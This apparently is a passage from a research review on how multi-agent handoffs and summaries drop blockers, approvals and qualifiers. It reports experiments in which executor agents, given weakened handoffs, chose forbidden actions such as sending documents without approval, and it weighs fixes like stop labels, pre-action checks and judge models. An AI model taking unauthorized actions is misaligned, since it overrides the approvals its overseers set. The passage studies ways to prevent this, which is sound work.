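For handoffs, the equivalent of pinning is stating the missing requirement in full. Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, most of which had weakened or lost a blocker, added the correct information from the original record, and ran each version through two executors.

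| Added to the handoff | Executor recognized the blocker | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except the prerequisite | 90.6% | 0% |
| All except the owner | 92.2% | 0% |
| All except the fallback | 91.4% | 0% |

The stop status matters most. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only a label that the action was blocked cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the prerequisite cut it to 73.4%. The executors had been told to stop for an explicit blocker but not for a caveat, which helps explain the difference. An executor could read "security approval is missing" as a caveat, but could not read "do not send" that way.

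A stop label alone prevents harm but stalls work. An agent that knows only that it must not send a document cannot tell what approval is missing, whom to ask, or when the restriction has ended. The other three fields supply this information in a few extra words.

The repair worked so well partly because the researchers knew the correct values and inserted them. In a working system, an agent has to fill in the fields and may do it badly. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a structured list of requirements helped a small model only slightly.

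### Checking before acting

Sun and colleagues also left the same damaged handoffs unchanged and told the executor to check whether the visible information authorized the action. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. They fell to zero when the researchers gave a stricter instruction, supplied the actual permissions, or used a prompt that required a request for human approval.

But 95.3% of the handoffs still had a weakened or missing blocker, because the check changed only what the executor did with them. Suppose the first executor notices that approval is missing and refuses to send a document. A second agent that later picks up the same handoff without an instruction to check will read that approval is a formality and find no record of the refusal, so it may send the document. The same problem arises if someone saves the handoff as a record or uses it to plan later work.

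Repairing the handoff helps everyone who uses it, whereas each recipient has to run a check separately. The check is still useful as a second safeguard, especially when an agent can look up the real permissions, but it can also block legitimate work. These tasks are a poor measure of how often that happens, because each contained an unresolved blocker. A fuller test would include cases where someone had granted the approval.

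### Comparing the summary with its source

A checker could catch errors after a model has written its summary. Belem and colleagues suggest generating several versions and rejecting those that change the source's certainty. They did not test this, but the control test of their judge gives a rough idea of how well it might work. The judge caught 91% of the sentences that the researchers had made more certain, and wrongly reported an increase in 9% of equivalent pairs.

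If a share $p$ of claims have become more certain and the rest are unchanged, the proportion of the judge's warnings that are correct is

$$\frac{0.91p}{0.91p + 0.09(1-p)}.$$

About 87% of the warnings would be correct for a model that inflates 40% of its claims, but only about 35% for one that inflates 5%, so someone would have to read roughly two false alarms for every real error. Real errors may also be subtler than the ones in the control test. The judge reads every pair twice, so choosing among five versions of a sentence would take ten calls to the model.

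Ordinary measures of faithfulness may not detect a lost scope limit. The guideline in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) allows a sentence to omit details or use broader terms as long as it preserves the original meaning. A judge following it might accept "older adults" in place of "adults over 60". The guideline is sensible for catching invented facts, but it can let through changes that broaden a claim.

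*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes more specific checks for whether a summary leaves out words such as "may" or presents a hypothesis as an established fact. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system that writes reviews of medical research, scans its own drafts for 12 kinds of overclaiming, such as generalizing from a study of one type of breast cancer to all cancer patients, or claiming long-term survival based on 12 months of data.

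A checklist tells the judge what to look for but does not guarantee correct answers. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which studied summaries of hotel information, found language models unreliable as judges of faithfulness. Simple statistical measures and software that tests whether one text follows from another agreed only moderately with human judgments. The human labels used to test the language models were of poor quality, so errors in the labels may explain part of the disagreement.

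*RIGOURATE* (2026) addresses a separate problem, overstatement in the source itself, by comparing claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in the rest of the paper. Training a model specifically for this task improved its scores for overstatement. This check needs the full paper, which someone summarizing a press release may not have.

Pinned rules are much easier to check because their wording never changes. After each compaction, a program can search for the exact sentence without using a language model to interpret it.

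### Choosing what to keep

Every remedy that names or copies a qualifier depends on someone recognizing that the qualifier matters. Agents may often have room to keep every instruction. The programming sessions in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* contained about six instructions each. If each instruction took 47 tokens, pinning them all would use fewer than 300 tokens per session. The difficulty is finding the instructions among the user's other messages and removing the ones that no longer apply.

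In a scientific paper, almost every claim has qualifiers. Keeping them all would save little space, so a summarizer has to choose which to keep. People choose differently. In the press-release trial, for example, press offices rejected many of the suggested statements about cause. The right choice also depends on the reader, and a model given only the instruction "summarize this" has no information about who that is.
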